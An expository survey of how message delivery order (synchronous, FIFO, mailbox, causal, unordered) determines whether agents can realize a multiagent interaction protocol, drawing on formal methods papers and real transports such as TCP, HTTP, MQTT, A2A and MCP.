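# How message delivery order affects whether agents can carry out an interaction protocol

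## What it means to realize an interaction protocol

An interaction protocol is a set of rules for the messages that independent parties exchange to do something together, such as complete a sale or arrange a loan. In research on multiagent systems, the parties are agents, which are programs that each act for a person or organization and make their own decisions. Designers write the rules for roles, such as buyer and seller, so that any suitable agent can fill one. The rules specify which messages each role may send, to whom, and usually in what order.

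Most protocols describe an interaction from the viewpoint of an observer who sees every message, but an agent sees only the messages it sends and receives. As a result, some protocols that seem sound are impossible for any group of agents to carry out. Whether agents can carry out a protocol often depends on the network, particularly on whether messages arrive in the order their senders sent them.

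### From the whole protocol to each agent's part

*An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2020) introduces five protocol languages by writing the same small protocol, Purchase, in each. The buyer sends Request to ask for an item, and the seller responds with Offer. The buyer then sends either Accept or Reject. If the buyer accepts, the seller sends Deliver, and then the buyer sends Payment.

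This description is a global protocol, which covers all the permitted message exchanges among the roles from the viewpoint of someone who sees everything. An enactment is one concrete run of the protocol, with its sends and receptions. Purchase permits two complete enactments, one with the messages Request, Offer, Accept, Deliver and Payment, and the other with Request, Offer and Reject. Each message involves two events, a send and a reception, which happen at different places and times, so the longer enactment has ten events and the shorter one has six.

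An agent needs instructions that it can follow without the observer's view. Its projection is the part of the global protocol that its role must follow, expressed using only the events that the role can see. In *On Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols*, Ferrando, Winikoff and colleagues derive projections by going through the global protocol one exchange at a time. They write a send where the role is the sender, a reception where it is the receiver, and nothing where it is neither. They keep the sequences and choices that connect the exchanges. The result for Purchase is as follows.

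| Global protocol | Buyer's projection | Seller's projection |
|---|---|---|
| Request, buyer to seller | send Request | receive Request |
| Offer, seller to buyer | receive Offer | send Offer |
| *either* Accept, buyer to seller | *either* send Accept | *either* receive Accept |
| Deliver, seller to buyer | receive Deliver | send Deliver |
| Payment, buyer to seller | send Payment | receive Payment |
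| *or* Reject, buyer to seller | *or* send Reject | *or* receive Reject |

The word "either" means something different in the two projections. The buyer picks Accept or Reject for its own reasons, so its choice is internal. The seller has the same two branches, but it waits for a message and follows the branch that matches, so its choice is external.

A projection leaves out some exchanges when a protocol has three roles, but none when it has only two. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, agent *a* may send one message to *b* or a different message to *c*. The projection for *b* is then "receive the message, or do nothing". Until a message arrives, *b* cannot know whether *a* chose *c* or a message to *b* is still on its way. This uncertainty is harmless here because *b* has no further step to take.

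### What an agent has to go on

In asynchronous messaging, a sender does not wait for the receiver, and a message may take any amount of time to arrive. A buyer that has sent Request therefore does not know whether the seller has received it until Offer comes back.

Chopra and colleagues make this a requirement on protocols. An agent's own history, meaning the messages it has sent and received so far, must determine whether it may send a given message. That permission cannot depend on events the agent has not observed, including future ones. The seller may use private beliefs to set a price, but those beliefs do not affect whether the protocol allows an Offer. In *Implementability of Global Distributed Protocols modulo Network Architectures*, Li and Wies (2026) identify making a branching decision and receiving a message as the only ways an agent can learn about the protocol's state.

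The definition of realizability rules out agreements made outside the protocol, such as two companies deciding by telephone whose agent goes first. Chopra and colleagues point out that an agent whose programmer worked from the protocol alone would fail to interoperate with agents that rely on such an agreement. If the agents need a message to coordinate, that message belongs in the protocol.

### Two tests

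A global protocol is realizable if its agents, acting only on local knowledge, produce exactly the enactments it permits and never get stuck. Li and Wies define this precisely with two tests.

The first is protocol fidelity. Let $T$ be the collection of local programs, one for each role, let $A$ be the network and $S$ the global protocol. Fidelity requires

$$L_A(T) = L_A(S),$$

where the left side is the set of complete enactments that the programs can jointly produce over the network, and the right side is the set that the protocol permits on that network. Equality cuts both ways. Programs that can produce an enactment outside the permitted set fail, and so do programs that can never reach the Accept branch of Purchase. (A particular buyer remains free to reject every offer it gets. The test concerns what its projection leaves open.)

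A global protocol treats each exchange as a single event, but an asynchronous network separates sending from receiving. To define the right side, Li and Wies first split every exchange into a send and an immediate reception. They then add every other interleaving that the network can produce and that leaves each agent's own sequence of events unchanged. The relative timing of events at different agents, which no agent can see, therefore does not count against an enactment.

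The second test is freedom from deadlock. A deadlock is a reachable situation that is not final and from which no further step is possible. A situation is final when every agent has finished its program and no message remains in the network. If a buyer could send Payment but doesn't, the situation is not a deadlock, because a further step is possible.

Purchase passes both tests. Each message after the first can be sent only once the previous one has been received, so at most one message is in transit at a time, and no message can overtake another. If every message arrives, the two projections produce exactly the two permitted enactments, and at every point before the end, either an agent can send or a message is in transit to an agent that is ready to receive it.

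*Inference of Message Sequence Charts*, by Alur, Etessami and Yannakakis, gives an example that fails the first test. Two clients update the amounts of uranium and nitric acid in the daily supply of a nuclear plant, and the two amounts must stay equal. A separate process manages each amount. The designer permits two enactments: the first client adds one unit to both amounts and then the second client doubles both, or the second client goes first. Starting from one unit of each, the first order leaves four units of each and the second leaves three. But neither client receives any messages, so neither can tell whether the other has begun. The uranium process may receive the increment first while the acid process receives the doubling first, which leaves four units of uranium and three of acid. Each of the four processes has then gone through a sequence of events that occurs in a permitted enactment,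 so none can detect the error. In the paper's example run, every message arrives before the next is sent, so stricter delivery order would not have prevented the error.

Alur and colleagues also show why the second test is necessary. In their example, two processes try to agree on a value, and the protocol permits two enactments, one in which both send *a* to each other and one in which both send *b*. Suppose that each process picks a value, sends it, and then accepts only the same value in return. Every run that finishes is permitted, so checking only completed runs reveals no fault. But if one process picks *a* and the other picks *b*, both wait forever. Alur and colleagues call a protocol weakly realizable if some set of local programs passes the first test, and safely realizable if those programs are also free of deadlock.

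Papers differ on which local programs they test. Li and Wies ask whether any suitable collection of programs exists. Ferrando and colleagues test only the projections, which is simpler but can be too strict, since a projection may fix an order that the protocol does not require.

### A failure that no delivery guarantee cures

The processes that waited forever had made incompatible decisions because the protocol contained a nonlocal choice, a branching point where two or more agents could each start a different branch without knowing of the other's choice. *Syntactic Detection of Process Divergence and Non-local Choice in Message Sequence Charts*, by Ben-Abdallah and Leue, illustrates this with two processes and two messages. Either P1 sends *a* to P2, or P2 sends *b* to P1. The protocol as a whole allows only one of these messages, but sending *a* is a permitted next step for P1, and sending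 *b* is a permitted next step for P2. If both act before either message arrives, the enactment contains both messages, which neither branch allows.

The agents have left the protocol as soon as the second message is sent, whatever order the messages arrive in. Ferrando and colleagues used a program to check whether a two-message choice of this kind is realizable under six asynchronous models of the network. It was not realizable in five of them, including one in which a single first-in, first-out (FIFO) queue carries all messages. The exception was a nearly synchronous model, in which each message must be received before anything else can be sent or received, so the second agent cannot start its own branch.

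Programming agents to accept an unexpected message may still leave them stuck waiting for each other. *On Communicating Finite-State Machines* (Brand and Zafiropulo, 1983) describes a user process that can send a request to a server, and a server that can send the user an alarm if it detects a fault in itself. The channels between them are error-free and preserve order. If the request and the alarm cross, each reaches a process that has no rule for receiving it. Adding the two missing rules lets both processes receive these messages, but the user then waits for the server to report that the request is done, the server waits for the user to acknowledge the alarm, and neither message ever comes.

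Crossing messages are a fault only if the protocol forbids them to cross. In Flexible Purchase, a variant from Chopra and colleagues, the buyer may pay at any time after sending Request, and the seller may ship at any time after receiving it, so Payment and Shipment can cross in transit without harm. Trace-C, a language that describes a protocol as a set of message sequences, has to represent this freedom as a choice between two sequences, Payment first or Shipment first. In the resulting projections, the buyer can choose the second sequence and wait for Shipment while the seller, whose choice is external, waits for Payment. Trace-C therefore rejects the protocol, although the nonlocal choice arises from the need to list message orders and not from any conflict in the trade.

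A genuine conflict has to be resolved in the protocol itself. In *Four Issues Concerning the Semantics of Message Flow Graphs*, Ladkin and Leue held that processes which cannot settle a branch independently should, in the spirit of the notation they studied, exchange explicit messages about which branch they are following. Li and Wies exclude the problem by admitting only protocols in which a single sender decides at every branching point. The restriction is justified because earlier work had shown that, without it, no algorithm can decide realizability in general.

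### Names and origins

Different authors call a protocol with this property realizable, implementable, enactable, projectable, enforceable or conformant. Ferrando and colleagues, who collected these terms, find that they all refer to the same concept. The qualifier "weak" has a less consistent meaning. A protocol that is weakly realizable in Alur and colleagues' sense may deadlock, whereas Ferrando and colleagues call a protocol weakly enactable if its agents stay within the permitted enactments, even if they cannot produce all of them.

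The question of whether a protocol can be realized grew out of the design of communication protocols for computer networks and telecommunications. Brand and Zafiropulo asked whether finite-state machines joined by FIFO channels can deadlock or receive a message they have no rule for. No algorithm answers this for all cases, because a channel of unlimited capacity can serve as the tape of a Turing machine. Message sequence charts, a standardized way of drawing scenarios for telecommunications software, later provided what Brand and Zafiropulo lacked, a global protocol to compare the machines against. In the 1990s Ladkin and Leue, and later Ben-Abdallah and Leue, found choices in such charts that the processes could not resolve locally, and in 2000 Alur and colleagues presented algorithms for deciding whether a finite set of charts is realizable. During the same decade researchers on web services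 asked whether choreographies, which are global descriptions of how several services interact, can be realized, and in 2008 Desai and Singh asked the same about business protocols among agents. These lines of work made different assumptions about message order. Brand and Zafiropulo built FIFO delivery into their model, while Alur and colleagues at first let messages between the same two processes overtake one another.

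## What a network may do to the order of messages

Researchers commonly distinguish seven delivery models, including the FIFO delivery between each pair of processes that Brand and Zafiropulo assumed and the free overtaking that Alur and colleagues at first allowed. The models range from synchronous communication, in which nothing can happen between a send and its reception, to unordered delivery, in which any message may overtake any other. Four of the seven use FIFO queues and differ only in which agents share a queue.

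### Seven models and one example

A sale with three agents is enough to compare the models. The buyer sends Address to the shipper, then Payment to the seller, then Note, a gift message, to the shipper. After receiving Payment, the seller sends Ship to the shipper. Suppose the buyer sends Note before the seller sends Ship, so the sending order is Address, Payment, Note, Ship.

Four receptions have 24 possible orders. In half of them, Ship arrives before Payment. No network can produce these, because the seller does not send Ship until Payment has arrived. Unordered delivery allows the other twelve, and stricter models allow fewer.

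*Asynchronous Message Orderings Beyond Causality* (Shimi, Hurault and Quéinnec, 2017) defines each ordered model by a short rule about which messages must arrive in the order they were sent. *A Map of Asynchronous Communication Models* (Chevrou, Hurault and colleagues, 2019) gives data structures that enforce such rules. The table applies the rules and data structures to the sale, with each message shortened to its initial.

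| Model | Messages that must arrive in sending order | Data structure | Possible orders of reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | all, each before the next send | one slot that all agents share | APNS |
| One shared queue | all | one FIFO queue | APNS |
| Sender queue | any two from the same sender | one FIFO queue per sender | APNS, APSN |
| Mailbox | any two to the same receiver | one FIFO queue per receiver | APNS, PANS, ANPS |
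| Causal | two to the same receiver, if the first send could have influenced the second | messages that carry a record of earlier sends | the three mailbox orders, APSN, PASN |
| Pairwise FIFO | any two with the same sender and the same receiver | one FIFO queue per sender and receiver | the five causal orders, PSAN |
| Unordered | none | one bag | the six pairwise FIFO orders, NAPS, NPAS, NPSA, PNAS, PNSA, PSNA |

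Pairwise FIFO keeps Address ahead of Note, because both go from the buyer to the shipper. It does not constrain when Ship arrives relative to them, because Ship comes from the seller, so the shipper may be told to ship before it has an address.

Causal delivery rules this out. One event causally precedes another if the same agent performs it earlier, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects the two. The buyer sends Address before Payment, and the seller receives Payment before sending Ship, so sending Address causally precedes sending Ship. No chain connects sending Note with sending Ship, so these two messages may arrive in either order.

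A mailbox also puts Note first, but only because the buyer sent it earlier. Neither the buyer nor the seller could have known which of them sent first, so the network has to supply that order.

In the sender queue model, the buyer's outgoing queue holds Address, Payment and Note in that order. The seller cannot take Payment until the shipper has taken Address, so a slow shipper also delays the seller. This model therefore orders receptions at different agents, which mailbox, causal and pairwise FIFO delivery do not. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, Alice cancels Bob's apartment and then reserves Carol's through a booking platform. Carol receives the reservation before Bob receives the cancellation, and the platform charges Alice for a night at Bob's. The three weaker models permit this because the two messages have different receivers.

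The shared queue and the synchronous model allow the same single order of reception but differ in timing. With a shared queue, the buyer can send its three messages before anyone receives the first. In the synchronous model, the shipper must receive Address before the buyer can send Payment. Ferrando and colleagues also distinguish two forms of synchrony. In the strict form, an agent cannot send until the receiver is ready. The looser form, "realizable with synchronous communication" (RSC), lets an agent send whenever the slot is empty. RSC is the nearly synchronous model from their test of a two-message choice.

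### A network as channels and operations

Li and Wies give a general definition that covers the queue models and the bag. It has six parts:

$$\mathbb{A} = (C, B, ch, ins, rem, b_0).$$

The set $C$ contains the network's channels. The set $B$ contains the possible contents of a channel, and $b_0$ represents an empty channel. The map $ch$ assigns a channel $ch(p,q)$ to each sender $p$ and receiver $q$. The operation $ins$ adds a message to a channel's contents, and $rem$ removes one. Either operation may be undefined. If $ins$ is undefined, the channel blocks the send, as a full buffer would. If $rem$ is undefined for a message, the receiver cannot take that message yet.

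In a FIFO queue, $ins$ appends a message at the end and $rem$ works only on the message at the head. In a bag, $rem$ works on any message present. The four queue models have the same operations and differ only in the map:

- one shared queue: $ch(p,q) = 0$ for every pair
- sender queue: $ch(p,q) = p$
- mailbox: $ch(p,q) = q$
- pairwise FIFO: $ch(p,q) = (p,q)$

(Li and Wies's introduction uses "mailbox" for one queue per receiver, which is the usual meaning. A later example in their paper attaches the names mailbox and senderbox to the opposite maps.)

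Four maps and two kinds of buffer make eight networks, but the four that use bags all behave identically. Every message carries the names of its sender and receiver, and an agent can take a message from a bag whatever its position. If all the agents share one bag, sorting its contents into a separate bag for each receiver, or for each pair, leaves every agent able to take exactly the messages it could take before. Splitting a queue does make a difference, because a message that was stuck behind another may now be at the head of its own queue. This leaves Li and Wies with five distinct networks, four with queues and one with bags.

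Causal delivery is not among the five. An ordinary queue or bag does not record which sends could have influenced which others, so the messages have to carry that information. Vector clocks are one way to do this, and Chevrou and colleagues use them in their most concrete causal model. Each agent keeps a list with one count per agent. When it sends a message, it adds one to its own count and attaches the list. When it receives a message, it compares the attached list with its own and keeps the larger count for each agent.

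In the sale, each message carries a list with the buyer's count first and the seller's second. Address carries (1, 0), Payment (2, 0) and Note (3, 0). The seller learns the buyer's count from Payment, so Ship carries (2, 1). A message must wait while another message to the same receiver is in transit with a lower list, meaning one in which no count is larger. Ship therefore waits for Address. Note has the larger buyer's count and Ship has the larger seller's count, so neither waits for the other.

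This rule refers to the messages in transit, which the shipper cannot see. When Ship arrives with (2, 1), the shipper can tell that the buyer has sent two messages, but not whether either was addressed to the shipper. A matrix clock provides this information because it counts messages for every combination of sender and receiver.

### Which models are stricter

One model is stricter than another if it permits only some of the other's runs. Chevrou and colleagues specified all seven models in Event-B, a language for formal specifications, and proved the relations between them with a proof tool. Unordered delivery permits the most runs, followed by pairwise FIFO and then causal delivery. Mailbox and sender queue are both stricter than causal delivery, but neither is stricter than the other. The shared queue is stricter than both, and RSC is the strictest.

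A designer can use the hierarchy to see which networks can be exchanged safely. If a system never does something forbidden on one network, it will never do it on a stricter one, because the stricter network adds no new runs. This reasoning does not extend to properties that require something to happen eventually. It also does not extend to freedom from deadlock, so a protocol may be realizable on one network and fail on a stricter one.

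*A Partial Order View of Message-Passing Communication Models*, by Di Giusto, Ferré and colleagues (2022), gives a different hierarchy, in which the sender queue is stricter than the mailbox. The queues work the same way in both papers, but Chevrou and colleagues compare runs, which place all events on a single timeline, while Di Giusto and colleagues compare message sequence charts. A chart records each agent's own sequence of events and matches each reception with its send, but leaves out the relative timing of unrelated events at different agents. Di Giusto and colleagues count a chart as possible in a model if the model allows at least one run that fits it.

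In the sale, the order APSN on a single timeline is possible with sender queues but not with mailboxes, because the buyer sent Note before the seller sent Ship. If the seller had sent Ship before the buyer sent Note, every agent would still have gone through the same events in the same order, and a mailbox would have delivered Ship first. The chart is therefore possible in both models.

Conversely, mailboxes allow PANS but sender queues do not. The seller receives Payment and the shipper receives Address, and neither reception influences the other. Swapping the two receptions gives APNS, which sender queues allow, and no agent could notice the change.

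Shimi and colleagues proved that, in general, a chart fits the mailbox rule exactly when it fits the sender queue rule. Both rules exclude the charts that contain a pattern called a causal knot. In the smallest knot, one message is sent causally before another but received after it, which causal delivery also forbids. But causal delivery can permit a knot of four messages. For example, one buyer writes to seller X and then to seller Y, while another buyer writes to Y and then to X. X receives the second buyer's message first, and Y receives the first buyer's message first. Causal delivery permits this chart because no chain of messages connects the two buyers. With mailboxes, the second buyer must have written to X before the first buyer did. The first buyer wrote to X before Y, and must have written to Y before the second buyer did. Since the second buyer wrote to Y before X, the second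 buyer's message to X would have to come before itself, which is impossible. Mailbox delivery is therefore stricter than causal delivery even when the two are compared by the charts they allow.

The remaining difference is that the two models have the same charts for Shimi and colleagues, while the sender queue has fewer for Di Giusto and colleagues. It comes from messages that nobody receives. Shimi and colleagues' rules constrain only pairs of messages that have both been received, whereas in Di Giusto and colleagues' definition an unreceived message blocks whatever is behind it. If the shipper never takes Address, the seller can never take Payment from the buyer's queue, although it could still take Payment from a mailbox of its own. When every message is received, Di Giusto and colleagues also find that the two models have the same charts.

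The two networks are equivalent in the histories they can produce, but a protocol designer cannot treat them as interchangeable. A deadlock depends on which messages an agent can take at a particular moment, and the two kinds of queue can block different messages.

For pairwise FIFO, causal and unordered delivery, comparing runs and comparing charts give the same answer. *On the Impact of the Communication Model on Realisability* (Di Giusto, Lozes and Urso, 2025) calls these models causally closed, meaning that if a model permits one run of a chart, it permits every run of that chart. The rules of these models depend only on the order of events at each agent and the influences between agents, both of which are in the chart. The mailbox rule also depends on the order of unrelated sends, which the chart does not contain.

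### Loss and duplication are separate from order

A network may lose some messages and still deliver the rest in order, or it may deliver them all out of order. In *Unreliability in Practical Subclasses of Communicating Systems*, Suresh and Yoshida treat loss, corruption and reordering as separate faults in a FIFO channel, any of which may occur without the others. Loss deletes a message from the channel, corruption turns it into a different message, and reordering swaps two neighboring messages.

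In their example, a sender transmits *start*, then any number of *data* messages, then *end*, and the receiver acknowledges *end*. If the channel loses *end*, the receiver keeps waiting, although everything it received was in order. If the channel instead swaps the last *data* message with *end*, the receiver acknowledges too early and then reports an error when *data* arrives, even though no message was lost. Their model excludes duplication because it requires that a fault never make the contents of a channel longer.

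The term FIFO is ambiguous when messages can be lost. Suppose the network drops Address and delivers Note. Under the rule of Shimi and colleagues, this is still FIFO delivery, since the shipper has received only one of the two messages and so no order is violated. The definition of Di Giusto and colleagues rules it out, because a message that never arrives must hold back all later messages from the same sender to the same receiver. The second definition suits a protocol in which Note makes no sense without Address.

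### What real transports guarantee

TCP, the transport protocol beneath much of the internet's traffic, numbers the bytes each side sends. The receiver uses the numbers to restore the order and discard duplicates, and the sender retransmits whatever the receiver does not acknowledge. Under the current standard, RFC 9293 (2022), each direction of a connection is a reliable, ordered stream of bytes. Two agents that use a single connection for all their messages therefore have pairwise FIFO for as long as that connection lasts. TCP does not order messages from different senders, or messages on different connections between the same two agents.

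Programs can easily lose this order without noticing:

- **Parallel connections.** The buyer's software keeps several connections open and sends Address on one and Note on another. A packet on the first connection goes missing, and Note arrives while TCP is still retransmitting Address.
- **Retries.** The buyer sends Address and gets an error because the shipper's server is overloaded. Note then succeeds, and the software tries Address again. The shipper accepts Note first, even if both messages used the same connection.
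- **Reconnection.** The connection breaks before the buyer learns whether Address arrived. If the buyer sends it again on a new connection, the shipper may get it twice. If the buyer does not, the shipper may never get it. TCP cannot remove the duplicate, because its byte numbers apply only within one connection.

HTTP does not guarantee that a server processes requests in the order the client sent them. In HTTP/1.1, a client may send several requests on a connection without waiting for responses. The server must return the responses in the same order, but it may process read-only requests in parallel. HTTP/2 carries many requests over one TCP connection as separate streams, and their responses may finish in any order. HTTP/3 replaces TCP with QUIC, which preserves order within a stream but not between streams. An agent that needs the shipper to process Address before Note can wait for the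 response to Address before it sends Note.

Message brokers, servers that pass messages between programs, make more specific guarantees. AMQP 0-9-1 preserves the order of messages that pass through the same incoming channel, exchange, queue and outgoing channel. It does not guarantee the order in which two consumers sharing a queue finish their work.

MQTT is a protocol common among small connected devices. By default, an MQTT 5.0 (2019) broker must forward one client's messages on a topic in the order it received them, provided they have the same quality-of-service level and the subscription is not shared among several clients. At the level that guarantees delivery at least once, messages can be repeated after a reconnection, so a subscriber may receive messages 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, with the first copy of each still in order.

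The programming language Erlang is the standard example of mailbox communication, and Li and Wies cite it as such. Each Erlang process has a single queue for incoming messages, but Erlang's documentation guarantees order only between one sender and one receiver. The queue therefore holds messages in order of arrival, which may differ from the order in which different processes sent them. A strict mailbox needs a stronger guarantee, and according to Chevrou and colleagues, implementing one in a distributed system requires a central coordinator or a form of multicast that delivers messages to everyone in the same order.

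Erlang also differs from the formal mailbox model in how it receives messages. Its `receive` instruction takes the first message in the queue that matches one of the programmer's patterns and leaves the others in place. A shipper waiting for Address can therefore skip Ship and handle it later, whereas in the formal model Ship would block the queue.

Two recent standards for AI agents get most of their ordering behavior from the transports they run on. One of them, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), lets one agent delegate a task to another. Version 1.0 requires a stream of updates about a task to deliver events in the order the remote agent generated them. If several streams are open for the same task, each must carry the same events in the same order. The standard has no equivalent rule for separate messages that the delegating agent sends, or for messages from different agents.

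The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data sources. Its November 2025 version sets no general rule for the order of separate messages. If the application runs the tool server on the same machine, the two can communicate through the server's standard input and output, which keep the messages in each direction in order. Over HTTP, each message from the application is a separate request, so a later message can overtake an earlier one. Responses carry the identifier of the request they answer, so the application can match them in any order. But if a cancellation overtakes the request it is meant to cancel, the server may ignore the cancellation because it has not yet received the request, and then carry out the request when it arrives.

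## Two messages from one sender: assume FIFO or reject the protocol

Two messages are enough to make realizability depend on the delivery model. Chopra and colleagues show this with a protocol called Want+WillPay. A buyer sends Want, which names an item, and then WillPay, which names an amount, both to the same seller. The seller sends nothing back. The projections keep the order of the two exchanges:

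- buyer: send Want, then send WillPay
- seller: receive Want, then receive WillPay

Unlike the agents in Purchase, the buyer sends its second message without waiting for the first to arrive. Both messages can therefore be in transit together, and on an unordered network WillPay may arrive first. In that case, WillPay arrives before the seller's projection allows the seller to receive it, even though the buyer has followed its own projection.

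### Two ways to treat the crossed enactment

Chopra and colleagues describe two mutually exclusive alternatives. One is to declare the crossed enactment valid, but the seller's projection cannot follow that enactment, so the protocol is unrealizable. The other is to assume that the network provides pairwise FIFO. The messages then cannot cross, the projections can produce every remaining enactment, and the protocol is realizable.

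Three of the languages that Chopra and colleagues compare describe a protocol as an order of messages and allow asynchronous messaging, and all three rely on FIFO. Scribble and Trace-C assume it from the start. Scribble is based on session types, which are formal descriptions of a conversation that a tool can check a program against. Trace-F, the language of Ferrando and colleagues, lets the designer choose the network, but Chopra and colleagues still group it with the other two because it rejects Want+WillPay under unordered delivery and accepts the protocol under FIFO.

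Language designers understandably prefer to assume FIFO. Sending two messages in a row is very common, and a language that rejects it is of little use. Chopra and colleagues call Trace-F without FIFO too weak because it cannot capture even this protocol. FIFO is also widely available, for instance over a TCP connection.

They object that assuming FIFO adds overhead and does not suit every setting. Many small connected devices can send and receive single packets but cannot buffer them, which is the usual way to restore order. A device without a buffer could drop any message whose number is not the next in sequence, but the sender would have to transmit it again, which wastes resources and adds delay. Delay also matters in fast financial transactions. *Concurrency and Asynchrony in Protocol Languages*, an earlier comparison by Chopra, Christie and Singh, made the stronger claim that protocols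 for such settings cannot support FIFO at all. The later claim, that the added delay is an avoidable overhead, is easier to defend, because a receiver with a little spare memory can always hold back a message that arrives early.

The objection about reach applies whatever the hardware, because a FIFO network keeps all messages between two agents in order, even unrelated ones. In an example from Chopra and colleagues, a buyer sends a seller a greeting under one protocol and a request for an item under another. If the greeting is late, the request has to wait behind it, though the two share no information. The seller might also have a use for WillPay before Want arrives, such as starting to check whether the buyer can afford the amount, and an imposed order of reception rules this out.

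The protocol specifies only that Want comes before WillPay, which can mean more than one thing on an asynchronous network. Both alternatives assume it means that the seller must receive Want first.

### Four meanings of "before"

Because each exchange splits into a send and a reception, there are two events on each side to compare. Desai and Singh (2008), in *On the Enactability of Business Protocols*, distinguished the four possible readings and gave them the abbreviations that later papers use. Applied to Want+WillPay, they are:

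- Send-before-send (SS): the buyer sends Want before it sends WillPay.
- Send-before-receive (SR): the buyer sends Want before the seller receives WillPay.
- Receive-before-send (RS): the seller receives Want before the buyer sends WillPay.
- Receive-before-receive (RR): the seller receives Want before it receives WillPay.

Let $s_1$ and $r_1$ be the sending and receiving of Want, and $s_2$ and $r_2$ those of WillPay. A message cannot arrive before it is sent, so six runs are possible. Ferrando and colleagues list the runs each reading permits, and the table arranges their lists by run.

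| Run | SS | SR | RS | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1\ r_1\ s_2\ r_2$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $s_1\ s_2\ r_1\ r_2$ | yes | yes | no | yes |
| $s_1\ s_2\ r_2\ r_1$ | yes | yes | no | no |
| $s_2\ s_1\ r_1\ r_2$ | no | yes | no | yes |
| $s_2\ s_1\ r_2\ r_1$ | no | yes | no | no |
| $s_2\ r_2\ s_1\ r_1$ | no | no | no | no |

The crossed enactment of Want+WillPay is the third run, $s_1\ s_2\ r_2\ r_1$. SS and SR permit it, but RS and RR do not. Whether it is valid therefore depends on what the designer meant and need not depend on the network.

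RS is the strictest reading. If Want arrives before the buyer sends WillPay, the other three conditions also hold, which is why Desai and Singh call RS the safest. SR is the loosest and forbids only the last run, in which WillPay is sent and received before the buyer sends Want. SS and RR lie between them, and neither implies the other. SS permits the crossed enactment, while RR permits a run in which the buyer sends WillPay first but Want arrives first.

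In the same year, researchers on web services drew nearly the same distinctions. *Bridging the Gap between Interaction- and Process-Oriented Choreographies* (Lanese, Guidi and colleagues, 2008) compares global descriptions of an interaction with descriptions of each participant's behavior, under interpretations ranging from synchronous to asynchronous. Ferrando and colleagues match its "sender semantics" to SS, its "receiver semantics" to RR and its "disjoint semantics" to RS. Lanese and colleagues have no counterpart to SR, but they add a "sender-receiver semantics", which requires both SS and RR and so permits only the first two runs in the table.

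SR is a poor guide for longer protocols because it is not transitive. Suppose a protocol lists three messages, M1, M2 and M3, in that order. SR requires M1 to be sent before M2 is received, and M2 to be sent before M3 is received. Both conditions hold if the agents send M2 and M3, receive M3, send M1, and then receive M2. Here M1 is sent after M3 has been received, which RS, SS and RR do not allow.

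Desai and Singh hold that each reading suits some applications. Their example for RR is a shipper that must have a merchant's order in hand before it receives a customer's question about the status of the shipment. Ferrando and colleagues give an example that calls for RS. Someone opens a bank account with nothing in it, asks the bank to add money, and then asks it to move that money elsewhere. To be safe from an overdraft, the customer should wait until the bank has received and processed the first request before sending the second. (If the bank finished each request before taking the next, RR would be enough.)

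Desai and Singh adopt RS as the standard of correctness for their own analysis, but their formal test does not quite enforce it. The test requires the sender of a later message to know that the earlier exchange has happened, but it counts an agent as knowing this once the agent has sent or received the earlier message. A buyer that has just sent Want therefore passes, even though it does not know whether Want has arrived.

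### A booking that went wrong

In an apartment-booking example from Ferrando and colleagues, misreading "before" costs Alice money when she switches from Bob's apartment to Carol's and has to pay for a night at Bob's. The platform requires a guest who changes her mind to cancel the old reservation before making a new one for the same dates, or else pay for one night at the old place. Owners cannot communicate with each other, and guests reach owners only through the platform. In the protocol for changing a reservation, Alice sends Cancel to Bob and then Reserve to Carol.

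Alice sent Cancel first but Reserve arrived first, so the run is again $s_1\ s_2\ r_2\ r_1$. Alice took the policy to mean SS and complied with that. The platform also required RR, so under its reading she broke the rule, though she could not have detected this from anything she observed.

Alice controls when she sends her messages but not when they arrive, so the problem does not come from carelessness on her part. Pairwise FIFO would not have helped her, since her two messages had different receivers. Ferrando and colleagues tested six asynchronous models, and three of them make RR hold for this protocol: the nearly synchronous RSC model, the single shared queue and the sender queue. Each of these three constrains the order in which different agents receive messages.

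Common platforms for building agents apparently allow the run that cost Alice a night's rent. Ferrando and colleagues asked the developers of JADE, Jason and Jadex which model their software supports, and all three answered that it was the mailbox model. If the answers are right, all three platforms allow the run, because Bob and Carol have separate mailboxes. However, two of the developers had to spend time working out which model applied, and Ferrando and colleagues had not yet confirmed the answers by experiment.

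Having Alice wait for a confirmation from Bob before sending Reserve would remove the ambiguity but add a message and a delay. Ferrando and colleagues prefer to keep the protocol simple when the network's delivery guarantees are already sufficient, so they need a way to check a protocol against both a reading and a network.

### Checking a reading against a network

Their check resembles the fidelity test of Li and Wies, but it tests only the projections and takes the reading into account. For a protocol $\tau$, a reading $m$ and a network $N$, the protocol is enactable if

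$$[\![\tau]\!]^{N}_{\mathrm{dist}} = [\![\tau]\!]^{N}_{m}.$$

The left side contains the runs that the projections can jointly produce on the network, and the right side contains the runs that the reading permits there. If the left side is only a subset of the right, the protocol is weakly enactable. *On the Enactability of Agent Interaction Protocols* (Ferrando, Winikoff and colleagues, 2019), another version of the same paper, describes the resulting system as more restrictive than its designers wanted.

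Ferrando and colleagues implemented the check in about 300 lines of Haskell and ran it on eight two-message protocols, under all four readings and six asynchronous models. None of the six is called pairwise FIFO, but causal delivery gives the same results when one agent sends both messages, because the first send always causally precedes the second. Their formula for causal delivery, as written, compares only messages with the same sender and the same receiver, which makes it equivalent to pairwise FIFO. The table gives their verdicts for Want+WillPay, where both messages go to the same receiver, and for the booking, where they go to different receivers.

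| Reading | One receiver, unordered | One receiver, pairwise FIFO | Two receivers, unordered | Two receivers, pairwise FIFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | weakly | yes | yes | yes |
| SR | weakly | weakly | weakly | weakly |
| RS | no | no | no | no |
| RR | weakly | yes | no | no |

FIFO changes only two of the verdicts, SS and RR with a single receiver. In the projections of Want+WillPay, the buyer sends Want first and the seller receives Want first, so the only possible runs are $s_1\ r_1\ s_2\ r_2$ and $s_1\ s_2\ r_1\ r_2$, whether or not the network is FIFO.

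SS permits both of them and the crossed enactment. On an unordered network, the crossed enactment belongs on the right side of the equation, but the projections cannot produce it, so the protocol is only weakly enactable. On a FIFO network, the crossed enactment is impossible, so it drops out and the two sides are equal. FIFO improves the verdict by reducing the set of runs the agents must be able to produce, without adding to what they can do. The same happens under RR, where the run that drops out is $s_2\ s_1\ r_1\ r_2$.

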